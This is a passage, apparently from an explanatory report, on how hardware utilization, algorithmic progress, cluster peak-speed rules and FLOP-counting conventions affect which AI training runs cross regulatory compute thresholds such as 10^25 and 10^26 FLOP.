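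Higher utilization lowers the cost of crossing the threshold. At 20% utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 14 million H100-hours, or $20 million at the $1.42 an hour that Patel and Nishball assume. At 40%, it takes half as many hours and costs $10 million, so more developers can afford to train models that the law covers.

Algorithmic progress lets developers train more capable models without crossing the threshold, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that would once have been above it. Better utilization doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't change the relationship between FLOP and capability. Regulators who want to adjust a threshold for progress should therefore use a rate measured in FLOP. A rate based on costs, such as Amodei's 4 times a year, could lead them to lower the threshold too far.

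More models above the threshold also mean more work for regulators. Epoch AI's median projection has about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At the projected growth of 4.6 times a year, doubling utilization would let the largest runs reach any given size about five months earlier. This effect is small compared with the uncertainty about investment and the number of developers. Epoch AI's conservative scenario for 2030 has 61 models, and its aggressive scenario has 528.

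A threshold based on a cluster's peak speed doesn't account for utilization. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Such a cluster would take 58 days to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilization, and 29 days at 40%. A regulator who knew only the peak speed couldn't tell how quickly the owner might train a model above that threshold.

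Whether a model crosses a training FLOP threshold also depends on which operations count. If a law counted repeated operations, a developer that used full recomputation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP with a model whose training needed only 7.5 × 10²⁴. The number format also matters when a regulator estimates FLOP from hardware. Dean, for example, equates 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 16 bits with 4 × 10²⁸ in 8 bits.

Regulators who have to estimate a training run's compute from outside face the largest errors. For Beam's pretraining, an estimate based on chips and dates, assuming 40% utilization, is just over the EU's threshold, while one based on parameter and token counts is a third of the threshold.
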